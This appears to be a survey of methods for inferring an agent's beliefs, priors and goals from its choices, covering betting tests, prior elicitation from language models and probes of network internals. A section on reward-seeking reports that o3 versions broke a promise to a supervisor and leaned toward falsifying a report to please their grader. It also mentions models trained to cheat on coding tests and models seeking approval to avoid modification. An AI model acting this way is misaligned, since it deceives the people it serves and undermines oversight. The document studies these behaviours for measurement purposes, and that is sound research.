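Suppose an agent wins one point for correctly saying whether a lawn is wet. The tester turns on a sprinkler and tells the agent, and the agent says "wet". This shows only that the agent's probability p that the lawn is wet is at least one half. To find p, the tester announces a lottery. With probability q, the sprinkler runs and nothing else happens, and otherwise the tester makes sure the lawn is dry. The agent's probability of a wet lawn is then q × p. The agent says "dry" when q is small and should switch to "wet" when q × p passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

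Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, apply this method to decisions in general. At the switching point,

q × Δ₁ + (1 − q) × Δ₂ = 0,

where Δ₁ is the expected advantage of one decision over the other under the first intervention, and Δ₂ is its advantage under the second. The tester knows Δ₂ because the second intervention fixes everything that affects the payoff. Here Δ₂ is −1, so Δ₁ is 0.6. Since Δ₁ is also p − (1 − p), this again gives p = 0.8.

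The tester then repeats the test with the sprinkler off, and the agent gives a wet lawn a probability of 0.1. The agent therefore believes that the sprinkler affects the lawn. If it had only noticed that the two go together, it might think that a wet lawn sets off the sprinkler, in which case switching the sprinkler by hand wouldn't change its forecast.

Finally, the tester leaves the sprinkler alone and infers the agent's probability s that it is on, using only bets on whether the lawn is wet. If the agent's probability of a wet lawn is now 0.45, then 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.45, so s = 0.5.

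Richens and Everitt prove that the method works for almost every task of this kind. Their theorem concerns *local interventions*, which change a variable based only on its current value, for instance by fixing or flipping it. If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its choices are enough to identify the probabilities and causal links among all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the payoff but not its average.

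The agent doesn't have to be perfect. When its regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, although the tester may miss weak causal links. If the agent in the example sometimes gives an answer up to 0.05 points worse than the best one, it might switch anywhere from q = 0.59 to q = 0.66, so the tester's estimate of p could range from 0.76 to 0.84.

The theorem assumes that the tester knows the utility and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. The second assumption holds for a forecaster but not for a robot that moves objects.

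### Goals that take many steps

When an agent acts on its environment, its behavior under a single goal reveals little. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who starts with no knowledge of an environment's transition probabilities, then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. With n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to determine the environment's 1,900 independent probabilities.

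Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, get around this by giving the agent many goals. They devised the bets that Nayebi later adapted, on how often an action will have a certain result. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a state, an action a and a possible next state, and let p be the unknown probability that a leads there. Also choose a number of tries, n, and a second action, b.
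2. For each k from 0 to n, give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start with a and then reach the next state at most k times in n tries of a from the chosen state. Or it can start with b and then reach the next state more than k times.
3. Find the smallest k for which the agent starts with a, and call it k\*.
4. Estimate p as (k\* − 1/2)/n.

The agent's first move commits it to one of the two bets, and its later moves cannot improve the odds. The theorem assumes that the agent can always return to the chosen state, so its best chance of winning each bet comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in n independent tries. An optimal agent therefore switches at the median of that distribution.

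Suppose a door opens 65% of the time when a robot pushes it, and n = 20. For k = 12, "more than 12" wins with probability 0.60, so an optimal robot starts with b. For k = 13, "at most 13" wins with probability 0.58, so it starts with a. The robot's first action switches between k = 12 and k = 13, so the estimate is 12.5/20 = 0.625.

An agent has *failure rate* δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The door-pushing robot would need a failure rate of at least 0.29 before it could switch anywhere else. In general, the error is at most

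√(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))),

which for this door and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.11. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, with one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n. For any δ below one, the tester can make the estimate as accurate as they like by increasing n, if the agent's failure rate stays the same for the longer goals. The bound is less useful for rare events, because the error can be much larger than the probability itself.

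The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, that its choices aren't random, and that the environment has finitely many states and doesn't change over time. Unlike Savage's theorem, it doesn't require the agent to rank every option. It also doesn't require the agent to be optimal.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which cares only about the next step may reveal nothing about its beliefs. Such an agent compares actions with one another, so if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The tester could fix this by adding an option that succeeds with a known probability, because the agent would then have to compare an unknown chance with a known one.

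The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned a model from a limited number of random steps and planned optimally with it. The tester saw only the agent's choices. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence.

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 300 |
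|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked quite well. Increasing goal depth beyond 50 helped very little. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' models. An agent with only 500 steps of experience has a poor model, and very precise tests will recover that model with its errors included.

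Richens and colleagues' main theorem is about the true environment, but they also give a version about the agent's beliefs. If the agent has a model and does nearly as well as possible according to it, the same procedure returns that model with the same bound on the error, even if the model is wrong. Unlike the main theorem, this version assumes that the agent has a model.

### One transition at a time

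In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose next action depends only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below one, there is some long goal on which it fails more often than that. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition.

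Their bets compare exactly r successes in n tries with exactly r + 1. The ratio of the second probability to the first is

((n − r)/(r + 1)) × (p/(1 − p)),

which equals one when p = (r + 1)/(n + 1). An agent that makes no mistakes prefers the smaller number when p is below this value and the larger number when p is above it. If r\* is the first r at which the agent prefers the smaller number, the estimate of p is (r\* + 0.5)/(n + 1).

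Take n = 9, and suppose the agent prefers exactly 6 successes to exactly 5, but also prefers exactly 6 to exactly 7. Then r\* is 6 and the estimate is 6.5/10 = 0.65. If the agent makes no mistakes, p must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, so the error is at most 0.05. For an agent with failure rate δ, the bound is

(1/(1 − 2δ)) × (1/(2(n + 1)) + δp(1 − p)).

With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.65, this comes to about 0.09.

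At a depth of 100, Lu and colleagues report an error bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the general formula of Richens and colleagues. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier paper already had a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for small failure rates. For a fixed failure rate, the earlier method becomes better as n grows. If an agent is willing to accept a slightly worse bet, its preference between r and r + 1 successes can be wrong by about the same margin in p however large n is. At a failure rate of 0.1, the new bound for p = 0.65 never falls below 0.028, while the older one goes to zero.

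Lu and colleagues also offer a certificate that the agent understands a particular transition. The algorithm uses the agent's choices to estimate a range for p, allowing for mistakes up to the chosen failure rate, and issues the certificate if the true p lies in that range. The tester therefore has to supply the true p, perhaps from a simulator or logged data. This makes the certificate useful for auditing an agent in an environment the tester already understands, but not for learning about an unfamiliar one. If a transition isn't certified, the tester can't tell whether the agent has a false belief or plans badly.

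In one test, Lu and colleagues had an agent navigate a maze with 625 states. The agent consistently found short routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

They also prove a limit on what behavior can show outside the certified transitions. Suppose an agent's failure rate is above γ on every goal in some set. For any lower failure rate δ, there is a different environment in which the same policy meets that lower rate on all of those goals. The two environments differ in at least one transition probability by more than

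(γ − δ) × (best chance of success) / ((2 − δ)n),

where n is now the maximum depth of the goals. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, a best chance of 0.8 and n = 10, the difference is at least 0.017. A tester who assumes that the agent is competent could therefore recover a model that explains its behavior well but is wrong about the world. The model might still be right about the agent's beliefs, but the behavior doesn't settle that either.

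### Random choices and hidden states

Nayebi allows agents to choose at random and requires low regret only on average. If one side of a bet wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an agent that always chooses the worse side has a regret of 0.89, measured as a share of the best possible chance of winning. An agent with a regret of 0.02 must choose the worse side less than 3% of the time. But if the two sides win with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, an agent with the same regret can choose the worse side about half the time. We can therefore infer an agent's beliefs from its low regret only when the bets aren't close.

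To estimate p for an agent that chooses at random, the tester adds up its probabilities of betting on "more than k" for every k from 0 to n, subtracts one half and divides by n. The guarantee covers the average error over all transitions, so a few estimates could still be badly wrong. A tester who cares about one critical transition would be better off with a test like Lu and colleagues'.

When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi asks about observations instead. A test is a sequence of actions and an event, such as seeing a red light after turning left twice. In a *fair bet*, the agent says whether the event will happen. Fair bets reveal only which outcome the agent considers more likely. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same optimal fair bets.

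*Threshold bets* solve this problem. The agent chooses between a prize if the event happens and a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with a known probability. The tester offers K tickets with evenly spaced probabilities and estimates the agent's forecast as the fraction of choices in which it bets on the event. Suppose there are ten tickets, from 0.05 to 0.95, and a coin has landed heads in nine of ten tosses. The all-coins learner from earlier has a forecast of 0.83 for heads, so it would prefer betting on heads to eight of the tickets. The two-coins learner has a forecast of 0.59, so it would prefer betting on heads to only six. The resulting estimates, 0.8 and 0.6, let the tester distinguish the two learners even though they always make the same guesses.

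The average squared error of these estimates is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²).

With ten tickets and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this to 0.15, and adding more tickets barely helps.

The tester also needs a way to ask several questions after the same history. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume the tester can reset the environment and recreate the history each time. They show that approximate resets add only a small, bounded error and require exponentially fewer attempts.

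*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two bets every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes's theorem still holds when some of the state is hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is partly because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without realizing it. The goals also have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it has made all its tries, and only its first choice requires knowledge. If the goals referred only to what the agent sees, the agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics. Nayebi's tests are therefore a better model of what an agent could learn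 from experience.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets can work. The agent chooses between betting on r successes in a row and betting on s failures in a row, so it compares pʳ with (1 − p)ˢ. If it prefers seven successes to a single failure, but a single failure to eight successes, then p is between 0.797 and 0.812. Richens and colleagues used these bets in their experiments. Cifuentes proves that with runs of up to about n, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

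### Memory and convergence

Nayebi also draws conclusions about what an agent must remember. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a winning probability of at least 0.8. An agent whose memory is the same after both will choose the same bet, or randomize identically, after each, so it must do badly on at least one. If a tenth of the tests involve a pair like this, its average regret is at least 0.0375. A tester who measures lower regret can conclude that the agent's memory distinguishes some of these histories.

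Under stronger conditions, two agents will remember the same things. Both agents' regret must approach zero on the same tests, and those tests must be able to reveal every difference that matters for a confident bet. Each agent's memory must also be *minimal*, meaning it makes no distinctions the confident bets don't require. Each memory state of one agent then corresponds to exactly one of the other's, although the two agents may encode them differently.

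The result depends heavily on the minimality condition, because large networks can store a lot of information that a given set of tests doesn't require and still have low regret. The result also doesn't imply that the agents have the same prior. For example, if the only tests are guesses about the next coin toss, the all-coins and two-coins learners both need to track only which face has come up more often.

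### What the recovered model leaves out

All these methods assume that the tester knows what the agent is trying to do. An agent that prefers to lose would choose the lottery tickets with the lowest chances of winning, and the tester would recover one minus its true forecast. Offering it a choice between two tickets with known chances would reveal this preference. But an agent that pursued its assigned goal only on such easy questions would pass this check, and different combinations of planner and reward could still explain the same behavior.

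The methods also recover a model of one environment, whereas a prior covers many. Suppose two robots with different priors explore the same building until they know it well. The tests will recover nearly the same transition probabilities from both, and the tester will learn almost nothing about what either robot would have expected in another building. To learn about the prior, the tester would have to restart the robots and ask for bets after many short histories, including ones neither robot has encountered. Even then, the bets would reveal only each robot's mixture, which doesn't determine its hypothesis class or prior. With language models, the tester can skip the bets because the models output probabilities directly.

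Finally, a model recovered from behavior may not exist as a separate part of the agent. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains the information in the model, and don't claim that the agent uses a model to plan. A huge table listing the right first move for every goal would pass their tests.

### When the tester knows less

Often the tester can't choose the payoffs or doesn't know what information the agent has. Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), study someone who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The observer knows how likely each patient is to be ill and wants to learn how the doctor weighs unnecessary treatment against missed illness. An optimal doctor treats everyone whose risk is above a threshold, which depends on how the doctor weighs the two errors. Uncertain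 cases help the observer because decisions about patients who are almost certainly ill or healthy reveal little about where the threshold is.

The doctor may be able to use only some decision rules, such as those that ignore part of the patient's record. Laidlaw and Russell use "hypothesis class" to mean this set of available rules rather than a set of environments. An observer who doesn't know the set has to infer it along with c. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is possible under a smoothness condition, which roughly requires that the disagreement between the best rules from different sets doesn't change too abruptly as c changes.

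A counterexample shows why some such condition is necessary. Suppose the patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a doctor treats everyone with a risk above 0.5. The doctor may think the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. But a doctor who has to treat exactly half the patients would make the same decisions however they weighed the two kinds of mistake. Watching more patients from the same population would never distinguish the two doctors. The observer would have to change the mix of patients or find out about the quota.

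Laura Doval and colleagues, in *Revealed Information* (2024), consider an observer who sees only how often an agent takes each action, and not what the agent knew or what turned out to be true. They characterize which combinations of utility, prior and action frequencies are compatible. For example, suppose an agent guesses heads on 70% of coin tosses, perhaps after seeing a hint about each toss, and earns one point for each correct guess. Its probability of heads must be at least 0.5 when it guesses heads and at most 0.5 when it guesses tails. These probabilities must average out to its prior, so its prior probability of heads is between 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

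If a correct guess of heads is worth two points instead, the agent should guess heads whenever its probability of heads is above one third. The possible priors then run from 0.23 to 0.80. Each utility gives a different range of priors, so an observer who doesn't know the utility can't tell which range is right.

### Designing a set of tests

A tester who has control over an agent's tasks can avoid many of these problems by following a few rules:

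- Fix the payoffs, and include some choices between lotteries with known chances. If the agent doesn't reliably choose the better lottery, don't interpret its other choices as evidence of its beliefs.
- Compare each event with a range of known probabilities, because a fair bet reveals only which side of one half the agent's belief is on.
- Offer bets both on and against each event. If the two estimates add up to less than one, the agent may have a credal set, or it may suspect that the outcome depends on its bet.
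- State the goals in terms of things the agent can observe.
- Restart the agent between questions, and ask the same questions after many different short histories, including unfamiliar ones.
- Ask about runs of observations as well as the next one.
- Measure regret on bets where the true probabilities are available, and use it to work out the error in the other estimates. Even 1% regret can make threshold bets inaccurate.
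- Test the most important transitions individually, since a low average error can hide a large error in one of them.
- Try the tests first on simple agents with known beliefs, including some that lack the structure in question.

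## Measuring the priors of trained networks from their responses

A tester can read a language model's forecasts directly after thousands of different short inputs, without the bets. The tester then has to find a prior that explains how the forecasts change as the input grows, and can use the network's training to choose which priors to try first.

### Why training on many tasks leads to Bayesian forecasts

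The network from earlier learned to forecast tosses of two coins, with biases of 0.4 and 0.6, that appeared equally often in training. Its penalty for each toss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. To minimize the average penalty, the network has to give heads a probability equal to how often heads comes next in the training sequences that begin with the same history. About 96% of the sequences that begin with nine heads and one tail come from the 0.6 coin, so heads comes next about 59% of the time. The Bayesian two-coins learner makes the same forecast.

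The argument applies to any collection of tasks. Let P be the mixture of the training tasks, and let Q be the distribution over whole sequences that the network's forecasts define. The network's average penalty exceeds the Bayesian's by

the sum over sequences x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero only if P and Q agree on every sequence. The training distribution is therefore a natural candidate for the network's in-context prior. It still needs testing, because real networks don't reach the minimum, and because the penalty puts no pressure on forecasts after histories that never occur in training.

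### Comparison with an exact Bayesian

On toy problems, researchers can compute a Bayesian predictor's forecasts and compare them with the network's. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for transformers trained to predict balls drawn from urns. Each urn held several types of ball, typically eight, in random proportions. A training set contained a fixed number of urns, so two priors are reasonable. A *memorizing predictor* spreads its prior over only the urns in the training set. A *generalizing predictor* has a uniform prior over all possible proportions. With eight types, after n balls, k of them red, the generalizing predictor's probability that the next ball is red is (k + 1)/(n + 8), which is Laplace's rule for eight outcomes.

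Networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few urns and like the generalizing one when trained on many. With an intermediate number of urns, networks started closer to the generalizing predictor and moved toward the memorizing one as training continued. The same pattern appeared when networks learned linear regression or classification from examples in their input.

Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that networks generalize when they train on enough regression tasks. They called this non-Bayesian because the networks' predictions aren't optimal for the tasks in the training set. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the predictions are optimal for a different prior. Raventós and colleagues also reported that, with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' urn networks kept drifting slowly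 toward memorization.

Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's forecast as a blend,

w × (memorizing forecast) + (1 − w) × (generalizing forecast),

where w depends on the number of tasks and the length of training, but not on the input. With three fitted parameters covering 11 training runs, the blend predicted the networks' outputs very well. It explained 97% of the variance in regression and agreed with 92% of the classifications.

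If this description is exactly right, a network partway between the two predictors has no single prior over urns. For example, an even blend of the two-coins and all-coins learners gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 10.6% and heads, tails, heads a probability of 10.2%. Any prior over coins would give both orders the same probability. A Bayesian unsure which of the two priors to use would adjust the weight w as the tosses came in, which would remove the difference.

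The comparison can only choose among the priors included in it. It also can't separate two priors that make nearly the same forecasts on the test sequences, which happens here once the training set contains very many urns. Testing the network on unfamiliar urns can catch a wrong choice, because a prior that fits only the training urns will predict badly there. For a language model trained on internet text, nobody can write down the training mixture, so there is no exact Bayesian predictor to compare it with.

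### Testing for any exchangeable prior

A tester can still check whether a model's forecasts fit any prior under which the order of the data doesn't matter. A Bayesian with such a prior that has seen part of the data must give the same forecast for the next item and every later item. The blend above breaks this rule because, after a single head, it gives heads a probability of 0.593 on the next toss and 0.586 on the one after. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) calls the rule the martingale property and uses it to test language models.

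Each model received 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and generated many possible continuations. The test checked whether the average toss or the relationship between successive tosses changed along the way. Running the same test on a Bayesian model with a uniform prior showed how much variation to expect by chance.

When the continuations were 25 tosses long, most models stayed within the expected range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Deviations were more common at 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on made-up patient records written in words. All these models are several generations old, so the results are more informative about the test than about current systems.

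Long continuations are a harsh test because a model with a 1% chance of going off track at each toss has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations.

They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, but the test shows only that it isn't Bayesian with hypotheses under which order is irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspected that a person made up the tosses would also fail, because people tend to avoid long runs. Any consistent set of forecasts also defines a compound process, and is Bayesian for a class that contains only that process. A failure therefore rules out some hypothesis classes, such as coins with fixed biases, but not Bayesian updating altogether.

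Passing the test reveals little about the prior. After 50 tosses, a reference Bayesian whose prior strongly favored tails differed from one with a uniform prior by only about 0.0001. Starting the continuations with no data would be more informative, because the two-coins learner would begin with two heads 26% of the time and the all-coins learner 33%.

### Sampling from a model's prior

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a technique that psychologists use on people. They tell GPT-4 a man's current age and ask how long he will live. They then pick a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, ask again in a separate prompt, and repeat the process.

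The answers should eventually look like random draws from the model's prior over lifespans. Suppose a lifespan h comes from the prior, and the tester uses it to generate an age d. If the model answers by sampling from its posterior, it gives a new lifespan h′ with probability p(h′ | d). This probability, averaged over the ages the tester might generate, equals the prior probability of h′, so once the answers follow the prior, they keep following it.

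Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question. The priors they recovered were much like those from earlier experiments on people, including when they changed the story around a question about causes. They also tested how well one recovered prior predicted GPT-4's new judgments of how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off. For proteins that turn genes on, the typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with a uniform one. For proteins that turn genes off, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26, although the recovered prior's predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers. These results only weakly support the recovered prior, since a uniform prior did almost as well.

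GPT-4's apparent prior for coins was stranger. When it saw ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in the next hundred, the chains drifted toward coins that always land heads or always land tails. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation in which the procedure produces this result, even if the model doesn't believe coins are so biased. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it has seen, so that 3 heads in 10 leads to a prediction of 30 in 100. The tester then tosses a simulated 30% coin ten times, which might give 2 heads or 4, and the model repeats that proportion. The chain wanders until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it stays. If it starts at 3 heads, it has a 30% chance of ending at all heads and a 70% chance of ending at all tails.

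Cui and Yu recommend starting the chains from different values, because the final distribution shouldn't depend on the start if the model is sampling from its posterior. GPT-4o mini failed this test for coins, and its results matched the predictions for a model that repeats proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed, and none of them had a prior concentrated at both extremes. GPT-4o's chains ended near all heads whatever the start. It avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. All the models gave stable results for lifespans.

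Chains can converge to the same distribution from every starting point without the learner's answers being samples from its posterior. The distribution can then be the wrong one, as it is for GPT-4o. This can happen even with a Bayesian agent. An agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias that always reports its posterior mean would answer (k + 1)/12 after k heads in ten flips. Its chains converge to the same distribution from every start, but that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the prior.

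The tester also has to generate data by the process that the model's answers are based on. Suppose a model has learned that half of men die at 40 and half at 80. Given a man's current age, it correctly picks a lifespan at random from those of men who live at least that long. The tester picks each new age at random between zero and the model's last answer. From 40, the chain moves to 80 half the time. From 80, it moves to 40 only a quarter of the time, because half the ages the tester picks are above 40. The chain therefore spends two thirds of its time at 80 instead of half, so the recovered prior is wrong even though every answer was correct. The error arises because the tester's rule for picking ages doesn't match the one that the model's answers are based on, and the tester can't detect this mismatch from the chain alone.

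### Fitting a prior to a model's answers

If the prompts give no reason to prefer one answer over another, the probabilities a model assigns to the answers might show its prior directly. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, turn this idea into a statistical model. They write the logarithm of each answer's probability, relative to a reference answer, as

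prior preference + evidence in the prompt + noise,

and assume that the prior preference is the same for every prompt.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told three small models that a random string of letters came from a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, and asked for the shift. A random string favors no shift, so they treated the evidence as equal for all 26 answers. All three models clearly preferred some shifts over others. Gemma 3 4B put most of its weight around a single shift, which the researchers suggest might reflect the traditional shift of three.

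This explanation raises a problem for the method. The prompt itself mentioned Caesar, and if the name counts as evidence for three, the assumption of equal evidence is wrong. The responses can't show whether it does, because adding an amount to an answer's prior preference and subtracting the same amount from its evidence in every prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. A tester could replace "Caesar cipher" with "shift cipher" and check whether the model still prefers three. If it doesn't, the estimate describes the model's response to the original wording and won't apply to other prompts.

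When the evidence is constant across prompts, the estimate is the average of the model's relative log-probabilities, pulled slightly toward equal weights. With 200 prompts, this average has narrow error bars even if it measures the wrong thing. In a simulation where the evidence varied but was known for each prompt, the method recovered a known prior much better than plain averaging did. With a real language model, someone would first have to work out how strongly each prompt favors each answer.

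Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes but don't contain enough information to answer. The benchmark's usual bias score combines how often a model guesses with the direction of its guesses. On questions about age, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both had high scores and rarely chose "unknown", but Gemma leaned much more heavily toward the stereotyped answer. This is a useful description of how the models answer such questions, whether or not a prior is the cause.

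A language model may also state a prior that differs from the one it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) proposes a way to compare the two. It specifies a class of predictive model, such as linear functions, in the prompt, then finds the parameters that best fit the language model's answers. The spread of these parameters estimates the prior in use, which the tester can compare with the prior the language model states when asked. The tester has to choose the hypothesis class in advance, and a large fitting error suggests that the language model isn't using that class.

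### Fine-tuning on small datasets

A network's assumptions also affect what it learns from further training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, uses this to test whether a network has learned a proposed *world model*, meaning a set of states and the rules that govern them. For a network trained on planetary orbits, the world model might be Newtonian mechanics. The *inductive bias probe* repeatedly fits the network to small synthetic datasets consistent with the world model, then examines how the network extrapolates. If the network has learned the world model, its extrapolations should depend on the states in that world model.

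In the coin game, a probe of this kind could help identify the hypothesis class. A learner that considers only the 0.4 and 0.6 coins needs to track only the lead of heads over tails. It is in the same state after one head as after two heads and a tail, and forecasts heads with probability 0.52 both times. The all-coins learner is in different states, with forecasts of 0.67 and 0.60. The tester could fine-tune copies of a network to attach arbitrary labels to some histories, then check whether each copy gives the same labels to other histories with the same lead.

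The probe wouldn't reveal the prior weights. A learner that starts with 90% of its weight on the 0.6 coin also tracks only the lead, so it groups histories in the same way as one that starts with equal weights. It is also unclear which learner the probe measures. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so the results depend on the training procedure as well as the network, and the finished network may not use the same states when it learns from its input. If changing the learning rate or the kind of dataset changes how the labels spread, the tester should hesitate to attribute the pattern to the original network.

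### Changing beliefs to reveal goals

If a tester can control what a model believes, changes in its choices become evidence of its goals. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this approach to test whether models aim to satisfy their *grader* (the automated process that scores their answers in training) or the people the grader is supposed to serve. The two goals lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what those people want.

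The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences as facts. Stating the preferences in a prompt doesn't work well, because models may not believe the statement or may recognize it as a test. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so the models had no examples of that behavior to imitate.

Their early experiments described only one authority's preferences, and these failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European law that required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want everyone to follow the law, and adopted the style. A model that serves its users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the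 grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers single ones, and another copy learns the opposite. The measure is the difference

(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them).

A model with a general preference for double quotes will use them in both cases, so that preference cancels out. A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference. For most comparisons, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds so that rates near 0% or 100% don't hide an effect.

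They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model can finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
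| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second task, which gave the models a reason to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Versions from later in training also sided with the grader more on questions of coding style, while their choices between other conflicting authorities changed comparatively little.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader. They attribute this to weak training, and the original model did favor the grader, but a measurement biased toward the grader would produce the same result. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provided a more independent check. On one style choice, the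 average difference in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This depends on whether the documents instilled the intended beliefs. If a model gains w from pleasing an authority, and believes with probability p that the authority prefers double quotes, the expected advantage of using them is (2p − 1) × w. Suppose the documents leave the model 90% sure of what the grader wants but only 60% sure of what the leadership wants. The expected advantage of following the grader is then 0.8 times the value of pleasing it, while for the leadership the factor is only 0.2. The model could care three times as much about the leadership and still follow the grader. A difference in beliefs can therefore look like a difference in values, and the researchers matched the documents in length, number and tone to limit this.

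The researchers also asked the fine-tuned models what each authority preferred. The original gpt-oss-120b usually answered correctly, but in one case the copy trained to please the leadership identified the European law's preference only 27% of the time. Recall returned to nearly 100% when the researchers left the opposing authority's documents out of training, so they think the model's bias toward the authority it was trained to please distorted its answers. Even a model that answers correctly may not use the information in its work, and recall during some tasks was low. The researchers found no clear case of a model expressing doubt about the documents, though a model could doubt them without saying so.

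If the method finds no difference, the model may not care about the grader, or training on the documents may have failed. Comparisons between versions of o3 are more reliable because every version learned from the same documents. Later versions might still absorb them better, which would widen the gap even if the model's goals stayed the same. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the increase. The other conflicts stayed stable, which gives their finding some support. That support is limited because a model that cared equally about users and the leadership would show no gap between them, however well it absorbed the documents.

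The method also can't reveal why a model sides with its grader. One model may value approval for its own sake, while another may seek it to avoid modification and protect some other goal. As long as both expect a grader to be watching, they will make the same choices.

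## Evidence from inside the network

A tester who can read and edit a network's internals can sometimes distinguish between descriptions that agree on all behavior. The three programs from earlier make practically the same forecasts in the coin game, but reading their code would immediately show that one uses two weights, another a lookup table and the third a library of sequences. A neural network has no such code, only the weights on its connections and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The tester has to work out what those numbers represent.

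### From a description to a prediction about activations

A hypothesis class, prior and utility don't by themselves imply anything about activations, because a network can behave like a Bayesian without computing a posterior. The tester has to add an assumption about which quantities in the description the network actually computes. The test then has four steps:

1. For each rival description, list the quantities the network should compute, such as the posterior weight of each hypothesis.
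2. Look for those quantities in the activations.
3. Find an edit to the activations for which the descriptions predict different behavior, and write down the predictions.
4. Make the edit and see which prediction is right.

The table shows how one edit to each program would change its probability of heads in the game with two equally likely coins, which land heads 3/4 and 1/4 of the time.

| Program | Edit | Before any toss | After one head | After one tail |
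|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | none | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Two weights | raise the heads-leaning coin's chance of heads to 0.9 when forecasting | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Lookup table | change the entry for "one head" to 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Library | delete every sequence that starts with two heads | 0.27 | 0 | 0.38 |

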